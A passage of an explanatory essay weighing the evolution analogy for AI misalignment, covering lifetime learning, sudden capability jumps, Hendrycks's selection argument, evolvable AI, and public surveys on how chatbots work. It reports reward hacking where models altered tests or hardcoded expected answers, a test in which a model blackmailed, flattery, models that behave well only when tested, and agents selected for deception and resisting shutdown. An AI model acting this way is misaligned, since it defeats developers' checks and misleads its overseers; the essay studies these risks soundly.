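Critics focus mostly on the third premise. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything a person can), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes two procedures that people easily confuse. When a program learns to play Pac-Man, an inner procedure chooses moves based on the screen, while an outer procedure, usually gradient descent, edits the inner one to improve its play. In human history, the inner procedure is the brain and the outer one is natural selection.

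The two cases match so far, except that a brain learns during its lifetime and a Pac-Man program usually doesn't learn after training. Byrnes and another researcher, Quintin Pope, therefore think training corresponds to the learning a brain does in one lifetime. In their view, the genome corresponds to the training program and the architecture, and the connections between a person's neurons correspond to the weights.

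The lifetime view changes what the ice cream example shows. In the usual version, evolution trained people to want meat and honey, and people switched to ice cream once they could get it. On the lifetime view, nobody switched, because people learn to want particular foods during their own lives. A child tries ice cream, her brain's built-in rewards respond to the sugar and fat, and she wants it again. Hunters on the savannah learned to like other foods because they grew up with them. The example therefore compares two sets of brains that learned from different experiences, while the worry about AI concerns a single model that learns in one setting and then acts in another. The example supports only the familiar lesson that a learner tends to repeat whatever earns a reward, so developers should be careful about what they reward.

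Barnett and colleagues make the same point in machine learning terms by distinguishing between training a network directly and training a program that will later train a network. In the second case, it is unsurprising if the network picks up habits that nobody could foresee. They think a person's upbringing shows how reliable the direct method is, because someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too.

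That example is less reassuring than it looks. Medieval Christians condemned lending at interest, but merchants found ways to do it under other names. Many of them no doubt believed what they had been taught, but this didn't reliably stop them when there was money to be made. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison with upbringing for a different reason. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that a culture shapes people as it does because of the brains people have, and that another species would react differently to the same lessons. They also point out that people's values differ a great deal even after similar upbringings, which is a bad sign for an engineer who needs the same result every time.

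Even someone who accepts the lifetime view may expect surprises. Suppose an engineer, not evolution, had designed the first human brains and chosen every built-in reward so that people would thrive on the savannah. She gives them a taste for sugar because they need energy, and curiosity because they ought to explore. A hundred thousand years later, she finds them exploring imaginary worlds on screens, refusing to walk under ladders out of superstition, and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. The results would puzzle her even though she had much more control than natural selection did. However, she left after designing the first brains, whereas AI developers can keep changing the rewards.

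Another difference, which seems to be the most important, is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't have made them want it. It could only attach desires to things they could recognise, such as sweetness or a baby's face. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about honesty and kindness before post-training begins, so developers can attach preferences to concepts it already has. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that a model can understand kindness without being kind, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk. This shows that knowing human values doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but it doesn't restore the analogy. People may be indifferent to genetic fitness because their ancestors lacked the concept, whereas a language model has the concepts its developers care about.

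### How suddenly new powers arrive

The fourth premise is about a change in circumstances. Everybody expects some change, but people disagree about how abrupt it will be. In this debate, a "sharp left turn" means a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. People often cite human history as a precedent for this, because humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

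In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope explains that jump differently. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they have learned is lost when they die. Once people could hand down a useful amount of knowledge, each generation could build on what the last had learned. Pope argues that the jump came from overcoming this defect, which AI training doesn't have. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of dividing it among millions of short runs and discarding what each one learned. On Pope's view, AI has already had the benefit that made human progress so sudden.

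This account probably oversimplifies how animals learn, since young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers. It also removes only one reason to expect a sudden jump. A jump could also come from AI systems taking over more of the work of AI research, and human evolution is no guide to that.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that whatever keeps it safe has to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues doubt that such a line exists. They write that Microsoft can't simply be switched off but also can't wipe out humanity, and that AI systems will pass through a long intermediate stage too. During that stage, people can find and correct faults, as OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares AIs to young dragons, which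 will roast their keepers once they are grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows anything about how to make them safer.

They are right about the dragons, but the record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 shows only that developers can correct the faults they notice. If a model behaved well because it recognised a test, developers would see no fault to correct. Christiano raised this difficulty for his own breeding analogy.

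### One fact and two conclusions

Both sides agree that natural selection could shape brains only through a small genome, while gradient descent sets every weight directly, but they draw opposite conclusions from this difference.

Barnett and colleagues think direct access gives developers more control. They expect a much closer and more predictable link between the training data and the result in AI than in evolution, where selection could influence people's motives only roughly.

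Yudkowsky and Soares think direct access makes human-like honesty and friendship less likely. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. The genome was too small to hold complete instructions for faking friendship, and the simplest way to make someone look like a good friend was to make them one. Similarly, people had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. Gradient descent doesn't have the genome's size limit, so it can train a model to give a friendly reply on each occasion without making it friendly.

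*Human Values Are Contingent* makes a related argument about sympathy. People wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. The authors guess that early humans needed to predict one another and did it by using their own brains as a model, which made them feel some of the other person's pain. An AI has no human body and doesn't start with a human-like brain, so it has to learn about people from the outside. The authors compare expecting an AI to be kind with expecting a robot arm to be full of blood. Biological arms need blood because of how animals are built. Even among animals, human-like kindness is rare. Male lions, for example, routinely kill other males' cubs.

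Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these are guesses about prehistory. They expect biologists to find at least one important cause of human kindness that nobody has thought of yet. They also admit that gradient descent has some preference for simple solutions.

A little algebra shows why direct access to the weights doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that a program must learn a rule from three examples: 1 gives 1, 2 gives 2, and 3 gives 3. The obvious rule is

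y = x

but this one fits equally well:

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The added part is zero for all three examples. For x = 10, the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 10 + 9 × 8 × 7 = 514. A training procedure that can set every number in the formula exactly may still end up with either rule. Adjusting a model precisely lets developers control how it behaves on the training examples, but its behavior elsewhere depends on which rule the procedure tends to find among those that fit the examples.

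Barnett and colleagues could answer that real developers have billions of examples and networks usually find something closer to the first rule. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that "be honest" may not be the simple rule for a network, since "say what the raters will take to be honest" fits the ratings at least as well. This disagreement about how networks generalise can't be settled by looking at human evolution, because natural selection didn't set the connections in anybody's brain.

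The disagreement also shows what the popular version of the argument leaves out. Someone who hears only about contraception learns that training is like evolution, but the supplement's gloomiest claims depend on training being *unlike* evolution. The two positions are consistent, because both processes might fail to produce the intended goals and gradient descent might also not repeat the accidents that made people kind. But similarities between training and evolution don't support the claim about kindness.

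Yudkowsky and Soares warn against loose comparisons with biology. In a footnote to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that someone in early 2023 might have said that language models were really at the stage of a lizard or an insect and only seemed cleverer because they specialised in English, as bees specialise in hives. They call this a stretch at best, because gradient descent is so different from natural selection. They also reject the hope that developers could get human-like kindness by raising AI systems in simulated tribes. They argue that even a second run of evolution, starting from something like a jellyfish, would almost certainly not produce the same values. The warning is sensible, but it also applies to their own use of the analogy, because if evolution's results depend so heavily on details, people can't infer much about gradient descent from one of those results.

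### What one example can support

An analogy can be used in an argument as an illustration, an existence proof or a prediction. An illustration helps a listener picture a claim that has independent support. An existence proof shows that something can happen by giving a case in which it did. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, ideally with an estimate of how likely it is.

Contraception vividly illustrates how a system trained to do something may not want to do it, and the example makes the many people who assume otherwise stop and think. It needs to be clear, and listeners need to know that it is only an illustration and that the evidence for the claim comes from elsewhere.

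Human evolution also works as an existence proof for a modest claim, that selecting for results can produce a mind that wants something else. The argument's critics accept this. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* does not object to it, and Sotala, in his exchange with Gao, accepted that creatures keep following their drives even when the original benefit has gone. He objects to a stronger claim, which he finds in many versions of the argument, that human history gives good reason to expect AI systems to depart so far from their training that nobody would recognise the original goal.

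Gao thinks the weak version is all that anyone needs, but that depends on what a speaker wants to conclude. If an AI could end up with goals that nobody intended, and the damage could be very great, that is a reason to test carefully and go slowly. It doesn't show that good results are "vanishingly unlikely".

Humans are the only animals that can understand what natural selection favoured and decide whether to care, and one species is too small a sample for a prediction of that kind. The result in humans is mixed, as the argument over birth rates shows, and both sides think that evolution differs from training in important ways. The question in Hanson's title points to another difficulty. If nobody can know what a mind will want in new circumstances, then people can't know what their own great-grandchildren will want either, since they too will live with technology that nobody has foreseen.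 The argument would then count against every kind of change, so people would learn little from it about AI in particular.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues for dropping the analogy altogether. It compares using the analogy to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all past wars, which is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else but absurd for someone who has information about the armies involved. In 2005, when nobody had a capable AI to study, evolution may have been among the best evidence available. Now researchers can train a model in almost any way they like and see how it behaves in new situations. Even poor experiments of this kind, the paper argues, are probably better evidence than the analogy.

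When a friend asked for a better analogy, the author had none to give. People learning how rockets move in space have to accept that nothing in daily life moves that way. The post argues that if the analogy doesn't hold, listeners who feel it has helped them understand AI are mistaken.

That criticism is too strict for the weak version of the argument, which the analogy does support. But it is fair when a speaker tells a general audience the story of contraception and then goes straight to extinction.

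### Models that cheat

Barnett and colleagues complain that the chapter with the evolution argument contains practically no research on real models. They have an interest in the outcome of this debate, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and they open by saying that their critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. Their complaint is still fair, given how much the chapter claims.

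The reviewers found the closest thing to evidence in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour. These include blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, ChatGPT's flattery, Grok's antisemitic outburst, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of cheating on programming tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares see these as signs of "alien drives". The reviewers reply that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours, and that most people rarely encounter them when using chatbots.

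Yudkowsky and Soares think that models' everyday good behaviour is weak evidence about their goals, because developers trained them to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison leaves out why people trust the coworker. They have known many other people, and they share the coworker's kind of brain and reasons for bringing cookies. Nobody has that background knowledge about a language model. But Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory has to predict something besides behaviour that nobody can yet observe. If unfriendly behaviour supports the theory but friendly behaviour isn't evidence against it, no test of current models could contradict it.

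Cheating is the most useful item on the list because it can be explained without a theory about alien minds. Researchers call it reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Developers and outside testers reported it repeatedly in models from 2025 and 2026, most often in programming, where a computer grades the work. Some models that were supposed to repair a program instead altered the test that checked it, or wrote code that recognised the test's questions and returned the expected answers without calculating them.

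These cases show directly what the evolution analogy can only suggest, which is that training can strengthen the behavior developers reward at the expense of the behavior they want. This happens in commercial products, even when developers are trying to prevent it. Readers can follow the explanation without knowing anything about foragers or moths. The developer wanted working code, the scoring program checked only whether the tests passed, and the model learned to pass the tests.

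Reward hacking also differs from the failure that contraception illustrates. People who use contraception have stopped doing what selection favoured, whereas a model that rigs a test is doing exactly what training favoured, because developers rewarded the wrong thing. Developers can fix this with a better measure, as Muir did with his hens. A better measure would not help if a model had learned the wrong goal even though the measure was sound, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Emergent misalignment comes closer to that case, because the models began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged.

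Cheating on tests doesn't show what a model ultimately wants, or whether it wants anything, because a habit strengthened by training would produce the same behaviour as a settled desire for high scores. Researchers can narrow down the explanation by telling the model plainly not to cheat, removing the flaw from the test, or giving it a task that nobody will score, and then checking whether the behaviour persists. They can also test predictions, for instance that a more capable model will find flaws that a weaker one missed, or that a habit learned in programming will appear when the same model writes a report.

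## AI systems described as an evolving species, and the human decisions left out

People also say that whole AI systems evolve as companies sell them, customers choose among them and rivals copy them, a claim that has little to do with training. A model that sells well gets a successor that resembles it, and a model that nobody uses disappears. This could be a kind of selection even if gradient descent had nothing in common with natural selection. But people do the selecting in a market, and descriptions of AI as a new species tend to leave them out.

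### Butler's letter

The idea that machines are an evolving species is almost as old as Darwin's theory. Samuel Butler, later a well-known English novelist, got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. In June 1863 he wrote to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. In his letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he traced all machines back to the lever, as biologists trace animals back to a common ancestor. He described the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He predicted that machines would become the superior race, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because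 they would need people to feed and repair them.

Butler recognized that people were doing the selecting. He wrote that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. Machines also need people to reproduce, and he thought they would for a very long time, though he joked that people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". Yet he called the machines' supremacy only a matter of time. He ended by urging people to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they couldn't, they were already slaves.

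Butler believed that people choose which machines survive but can't prevent the outcome. The modern dispute is largely about whether both can be true of AI.

### Competition among AI systems

The best-known modern argument that natural selection applies to AI systems is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which Dan Hendrycks, director of the American research organisation Center for AI Safety, wrote for a wide audience. It relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread more than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes, so a population of products can meet them.

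Hendrycks thinks AI systems clearly meet the conditions for natural selection: variation, retention and differences in fitness. They vary because companies, armies and private users adapt models to different needs. Developers can retain traits without copying a model exactly, by training it further, reusing its data or architecture in a new one, or imitating a competitor's. Fitness means how far a system spreads, and customers make some systems spread further than others. He gives web browsers as an example from another technology. Chrome gained features that attracted users, while Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many websites, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022.

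Hendrycks argues that such selection favours dangerous traits. Suppose one company tells its AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to go unnoticed. When that is profitable, the careful company loses business or relaxes its rule. Hendrycks expects competition to reward deception, the pursuit of influence and resistance to being switched off in the same way, and to push companies to drop human checks that slow them down. One conscientious developer can't prevent this, because less conscientious ones will outcompete it.

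A small advantage would be enough for lax agents to become the majority. If one agent in ten follows the lax rule, and the lax agents' numbers grow 10 per cent more than the strict agents' with each round of upgrades, the ratio of lax to strict agents starts at 1 to 9 and is multiplied by 1.1 each round. After 24 rounds, most agents are lax. If fines and lost customers also reduce the lax agents' numbers by a fifth each round, the ratio is instead multiplied by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and after 24 rounds only about one agent in 200 is lax. Both populations meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, so we can conclude from the conditions that some kind of agent will spread, but not which kind.

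Hendrycks also uses the word "selfish" very broadly, to mean behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it, but the fluke intends no harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats the argument more briefly, counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people without jobs, even if it has no idea what a human is. A combine harvester would also meet that definition. Markets will very probably produce plenty of AI that is selfish in this sense, since customers pay for machines that save labour. But that would not be evidence that AI systems will lie to their owners or refuse to be switched off, and those are the possibilities that make the argument frightening.

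### Whether the selection is blind

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs do too. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich respond that the difference matters for the traits that result, though not for the three conditions. Hendrycks's evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from animals that nobody bred, such as lions that kill their rivals' cubs and cuckoos that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. Most dogs became gentler under selection because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding.

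To compare such cases, they borrow an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as a matter of degree. A population can be a typical or marginal case of Darwinian evolution, depending on how accurately its members copy themselves and how small the changes are, among other things. AI systems are far from typical. Companies take ideas from rivals as well as from their own earlier products, so the lines of descent mix. Engineers sometimes replace a design altogether, whereas evolution mostly proceeds by small changes. It isn't clear what would count as a mutation. They think the most important difference is that people with some foresight decide what to try and what to keep.

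Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they have escaped and breed as they like. House cats are somewhere in between, since most of them choose their own mates. In a popular version of the paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) applied this test to AI and concluded that it was still domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing with other models in the wild. If models do much of the work on their successors, the test is whether anybody at the company really decides what to keep and release, or only approves what the models propose.

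Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome of domestication depends on what the people doing the selecting want. They say a domesticated AI system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the AI systems that kill most efficiently.

Competition could still produce something none of those people want. Boudry and Friederich look to two earlier technologies for guidance. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about crashes, regulators set standards and courts award damages. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the settlements helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of electricity, although early critics predicted that competition between operators would weaken safety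 standards.

These examples are encouraging where customers can see the harm. Customers notice plane crashes, but ChatGPT's users tended to give its flattery a thumbs-up. Hendrycks lists both being useful and appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI system spread. He also mentions the companies that copied TikTok's short clips because people found them hard to stop watching. A market can therefore select for deceptive products even when people make every choice in it. This conclusion is weaker than Hendrycks's, since an addictive app has no goals of its own, but it doesn't depend on blind selection.

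Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aeroplanes and reactors, because it can go wrong in many more ways and engineers understand much less about how it works. Their reply, which is a good answer to Hendrycks, is that breeders were ignorant too. Breeders' ignorance caused accidents, such as new varieties of potato that turned out to be poisonous, but it didn't make their crops selfish.

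They also consider an AI system that works out how people are selecting it and hides its real motives. They object that such a system would already have to be selfish, and natural selection was supposed to explain that selfishness. The objection is fair, but it applies only to the evolutionary explanation of deception. They don't rule out that a deceptive system could arise in some other way, and Christiano's worry about models that behave well only in training doesn't depend on natural selection.

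Both sides agree that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for money and computing power over many generations, selection would probably favour those that preserved themselves and resisted control. Boudry reports that writing the paper made Friederich, who had been the more worried of the two, less worried about evolution in particular, and led Boudry himself to take evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

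### Biologists on AI that could evolve

In April 2026 two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, made the conditional claim central to their paper *Evolvable AI* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). They consider systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use could themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and think such systems "may soon emerge" from current trends. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domesticated and feral AI, so the two groups disagree mostly about how near the feral case is.

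They also draw different lessons from how AI differs from animals. According to a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, instead of waiting for useful mutations. Steels finds the possible speed "deeply alarming". Boudry and Friederich see deliberate design as a reason to call the process less Darwinian. Both views can be right, because a less Darwinian process can still be fast. But we can't tell from its speed whether it will produce selfish or docile systems.

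*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates several processes that people call AI evolution. Selection among existing models or agents is Darwinian. The process is Lamarckian if later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned, as when a company trains a new model on an old one's best answers. The name comes from the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. In a third kind, called agent-directed, AI agents control where effort goes in the search for improvements. Someone who hears only that "AI is evolving" can't tell whether a company picked the best of five models or AI agents are choosing what to try next.

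Müller and colleagues recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under central human control. This control must be "absolute and complete", according to the institute's summary. Taken literally, that would be hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can copy them.

Boudry replied in PNAS and made his case to the public in a Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), using Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they invoke the Rio Declaration's precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle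 supports acting early but doesn't help anyone judge how near the danger is.

In a second response in the same journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the contrast between breeder and ecosystem useful but think regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing a system's ability to evolve by examining both the model and everything around it. The suggestion is sensible, because the same weights could run under close supervision in one place and inside a program that starts new copies by itself in another.

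Two other biologists, Rainey and Hochberg (2025), suggest in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that natural selection would act on them as a unit, though they call the question speculative. Something similar happened when one simple cell came to live inside another and the pair gave rise to the complex cells of animals and plants. A summary from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology lists people's growing reliance on AI among the early signs of such a change, and adds that the outcome depends on how societies govern it.

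Coverage for the public dropped some of this caution. Müller and colleagues wrote that evolvable AI may soon emerge, but Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) told readers that, according to the paper, "we are entering the era" of such systems. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* used the word "inevitable" in its headline.

### The objection about responsibility

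In *Darwin in the machine* (2025), published in AI & Society, Selin Nugent examines evolutionary language in three fields: evolutionary computing, which borrows mutation and selection to solve problems; Artificial Life, which tries to reproduce features of living things in software; and research on whether AI could destroy humanity. She finds that biological words encourage people to imagine an AI system as a separate, autonomous individual, and sometimes as a non-human species under the same pressures as living ones. She thinks researchers can keep taking ideas from biology, but asks them to consider where the comparison fails and to work with other disciplines against misinformation.

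In her encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues that companies sell AI as inevitable and that automated decisions make it harder to see who is accountable. For example, in 2025 the Albanian prime minister announced that a chatbot would become a cabinet minister and decide on public contracts. Bender thinks this lets elected politicians avoid judgments that are theirs to make. The entry doesn't discuss descriptions of AI as evolving, growing or bred. Her closest remark is about "AI winters", the periods when funding was scarce. She points out that the phrase favors the field's supporters, since it treats money as sunlight.

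An article in The Conversation (2026) links wording to accountability more explicitly. It blames the myth of "autonomous technology", a phrase the political theorist Langdon Winner used in 1977 for the belief that machines have taken on a life of their own. It recommends that writers avoid making AI the subject of a sentence when it is a tool, and choose verbs such as "compute" and "predict" over "dream" and "imagine".

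These criticisms can be combined into one argument. "Evolve" describes change that nobody brings about, so people who hear that AI is evolving come to think of its development as a natural process. They don't expect anyone to stop a natural process or take the blame for it, so they see AI development as inevitable and hold companies less responsible for what they build and release.

Anyone can check the claim that "evolve" leaves out human decisions by looking at how people use the word. "The model evolved a habit of flattering users" doesn't mention a company, whereas "OpenAI rewarded answers that users liked" does. The rest of the argument consists of empirical claims about readers: that the word makes them picture a natural process, that this picture makes development seem inevitable, and that they then blame companies less. Nugent analyses what researchers write and describes the effect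 on wider audiences only as potential. Neither Bender nor the article in The Conversation reports a test of that effect. Researchers could test it directly by describing the same accident to two groups, using "evolved" for only one, and asking both who should pay for the damage.

The effect may not be simple, because people often blame somebody for a natural process. Rabbits in Australia multiplied without any help, but Australians still blame the settlers who released them, so even calling AI an "invasive species" may make a reader wonder who introduced it. A person can also be certain that somebody will build powerful AI and still want a company punished for releasing a dangerous model.

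The writers who use evolutionary language most urgently also want more control over companies. Hendrycks calls for constraints on AI agents and for institutions that encourage cooperation. He writes that corporations and governments will adopt the most effective agents, but he describes them as having little choice. This is a claim about competition, and replacing the word "evolve" doesn't refute it. If Hendrycks is right about the competitive pressure, blaming one company won't achieve much, and governments would have to impose rules on all companies at once.

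Accountability can also weaken for reasons that would remain even if journalists stopped saying that AI "evolves". Bender takes four from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum: many people have a hand in a computer system, software licences deny liability, people accept bugs as normal, and the computer is the easiest thing to blame.

### The person in the farm and the kennel

Even if evolutionary wording weakens responsibility, the language of growing and breeding may not. Unlike wild species, farmed crops and bred animals have owners. A farmer chooses what to plant, a breeder chooses which animals to mate, and both have to answer for the results. In English law, for instance, a farmer whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops generally has to pay for the damage, even if he was not careless. People can tell who is responsible without understanding how the animals' brains work.

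Grammar also helps show that people make the decisions. When Olah and Amodei say "we grow them", the subject is the developer. When people use "breed" of livestock, the subject is nearly always a person. "Evolve" doesn't mention anyone who selects, unless the speaker adds a market or an army. Gentner's theory gives some reason to think this matters, since listeners prefer to carry over connected relations, and in farming the relations "chooses", "keeps" and "answers for" belong together. But this, too, is a prediction about listeners, and someone might take from the farm only that crops are unpredictable, as Twyman did from his uncle's peach trees.

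Comparing AI training to growing crops can also give companies an excuse. Farmers blame poor harvests on the weather, often rightly, and a company that says it only grows its models could likewise blame their faults on things outside its control. Bender is suspicious of developers who call their systems' abilities mysterious, because the developers' claims about those abilities rest on a limited set of tests. A speaker who explains that nobody wrote the weights should therefore add that people chose the data, the rewards and the release date.

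Comparing AI training to breeding rather than evolution makes it harder for developers to avoid blame, because breeders choose which animals reproduce. Pug breeders didn't design the dogs' windpipes, but they chose the parents, as developers choose which version of a model to release. The analogy is less clear about who is responsible after the sale. A dangerous dog's owner is usually held responsible for a bite, while the breeder may never hear of it. If one company publishes a model's weights, a second adapts them and a customer misuses the result, the analogy provides no obvious rule for dividing the blame.

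## What people already believe about AI and about evolution

People who call AI "grown" usually want to correct the mistaken belief that programmers wrote a chatbot's behaviour line by line. The word can only help listeners who hold that belief. Whether comparisons with evolution and breeding help depends on what listeners know about biology. Pollsters have asked the public how chatbots work, and education researchers have studied for decades what students get wrong about natural selection.

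### How people think a chatbot answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults. They weighted the sample to match the population and published the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that re-analyses the data, gives the results of two questions about how chatbots work.

One question was about what the AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. The most popular answer, with 45 per cent, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, so two thirds chose one of these two wrong answers. Only 28 per cent chose the right one, that it is guessing which words should come next from patterns it has learned, and 6 per cent thought a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27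 per cent choosing the right answer and 44 per cent the database.

Comparing training to growing something addresses only part of this. Someone who learns that nobody wrote a model's behaviour has a reason to stop thinking that the model follows a script. They can still believe it is a database, because it is easy to imagine a database that grew.

The other question was how AI systems learn to write. The best answer, that they read huge amounts of text, was chosen by 39 per cent, while 33 per cent thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing. Older people were more likely to think this, and the people who do are the natural audience for the growing analogy. Another 23 per cent said that people typed in answers to millions of questions. This answer is wrong according to the blog post, but it roughly describes one part of post-training.

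These figures probably make people's beliefs look firmer than they are. The shares for the first question add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that respondents couldn't say they weren't sure. In May 2023 the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 US adults a similar question and did give them that option. *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (Sidoti and Vogels, 2023) reports that 53 per cent said they weren't sure. Another 32 per cent correctly answered that models such as ChatGPT produce answers from word patterns they learned earlier, and only 15 per cent chose a wrong answer. ChatGPT was about six months old at the time, so fewer people would probably be unsure now. Pew's right answer also mentioned text "pulled from the internet", so someone who thought that ChatGPT searches the web might have picked it. Still, many of the people who chose the database in 2025 may have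 been guessing, which would make them easier to correct than if they firmly believed it.

The database answer is also less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) therefore recommends asking whether a system relies only on what it learned in training or also retrieves current material. Even a chatbot that searches usually composes its reply token by token rather than copying out an exact answer. The paper also finds some sign of the database belief in academic publishers' rules on AI. One policy focuses on the risk that a model will reproduce a text almost word for word, although models more often paraphrase without credit or borrow the structure of an argument.

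The blog's author worries that people who believe in the database will trust chatbots too much. This would follow if they thought the database was always right, but most Americans expect mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and a majority said that it makes things up at least sometimes. In the Searchlight survey, only 51 per cent knew what it means to say that an AI "hallucinates", and 21 per cent thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind. However, people can know that chatbots invent things without knowing the word for it.

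People can hear a lot about AI without knowing how it works. In February 2026, 48 per cent of the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent in 2022. Chatbots were the first technology that came to mind for 29 per cent, and robots or science fiction for 8 per cent. Two months later, the polling firm YouGov found that 34 per cent of Americans, and 41 per cent of daily AI users, knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model". But knowing the abbreviation is a poor test of understanding, because a person can explain quite well what a chatbot does without having heard of an "LLM".

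Tests of whether people know what AI can do have a different weakness. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about 16 abilities that AI may or may not have. About a quarter of respondents got at least 12 right. Of these, 79 per cent called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the lowest scorers. This gap may not mean that people worry more once they know more, because the survey can't separate understanding from attitude. Respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and someone who simply fears AI would get both right without knowing anything about training.

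### The comparisons people make themselves

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans to give the best metaphor for how AI works by completing the sentence "AI is like ..." and adding a reason. A multiple-choice question might have led people to pick a picture of AI that they would never have thought of. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, in twelve monthly rounds between May 2023 and August 2024. The samples closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. The researchers told participants that they cared about how people were thinking, not about accuracy.

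The researchers discarded 276 answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used a language model and a clustering program to group these by meaning into 50 clusters, then merged the clusters by hand into 20 types. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10 per cent each, followed by search engines (9 per cent), assistants and robots (8 per cent each), computers (7 per cent), and libraries and encyclopedias (5 per cent). Search engines and libraries together come to 14 per cent, far below the 45 per cent who chose the database when a survey offered it. The two figures measure different things, since someone who calls AI a tool may also think it uses a database, but the gap fits the suspicion that many of the 45 per cent were guessing.

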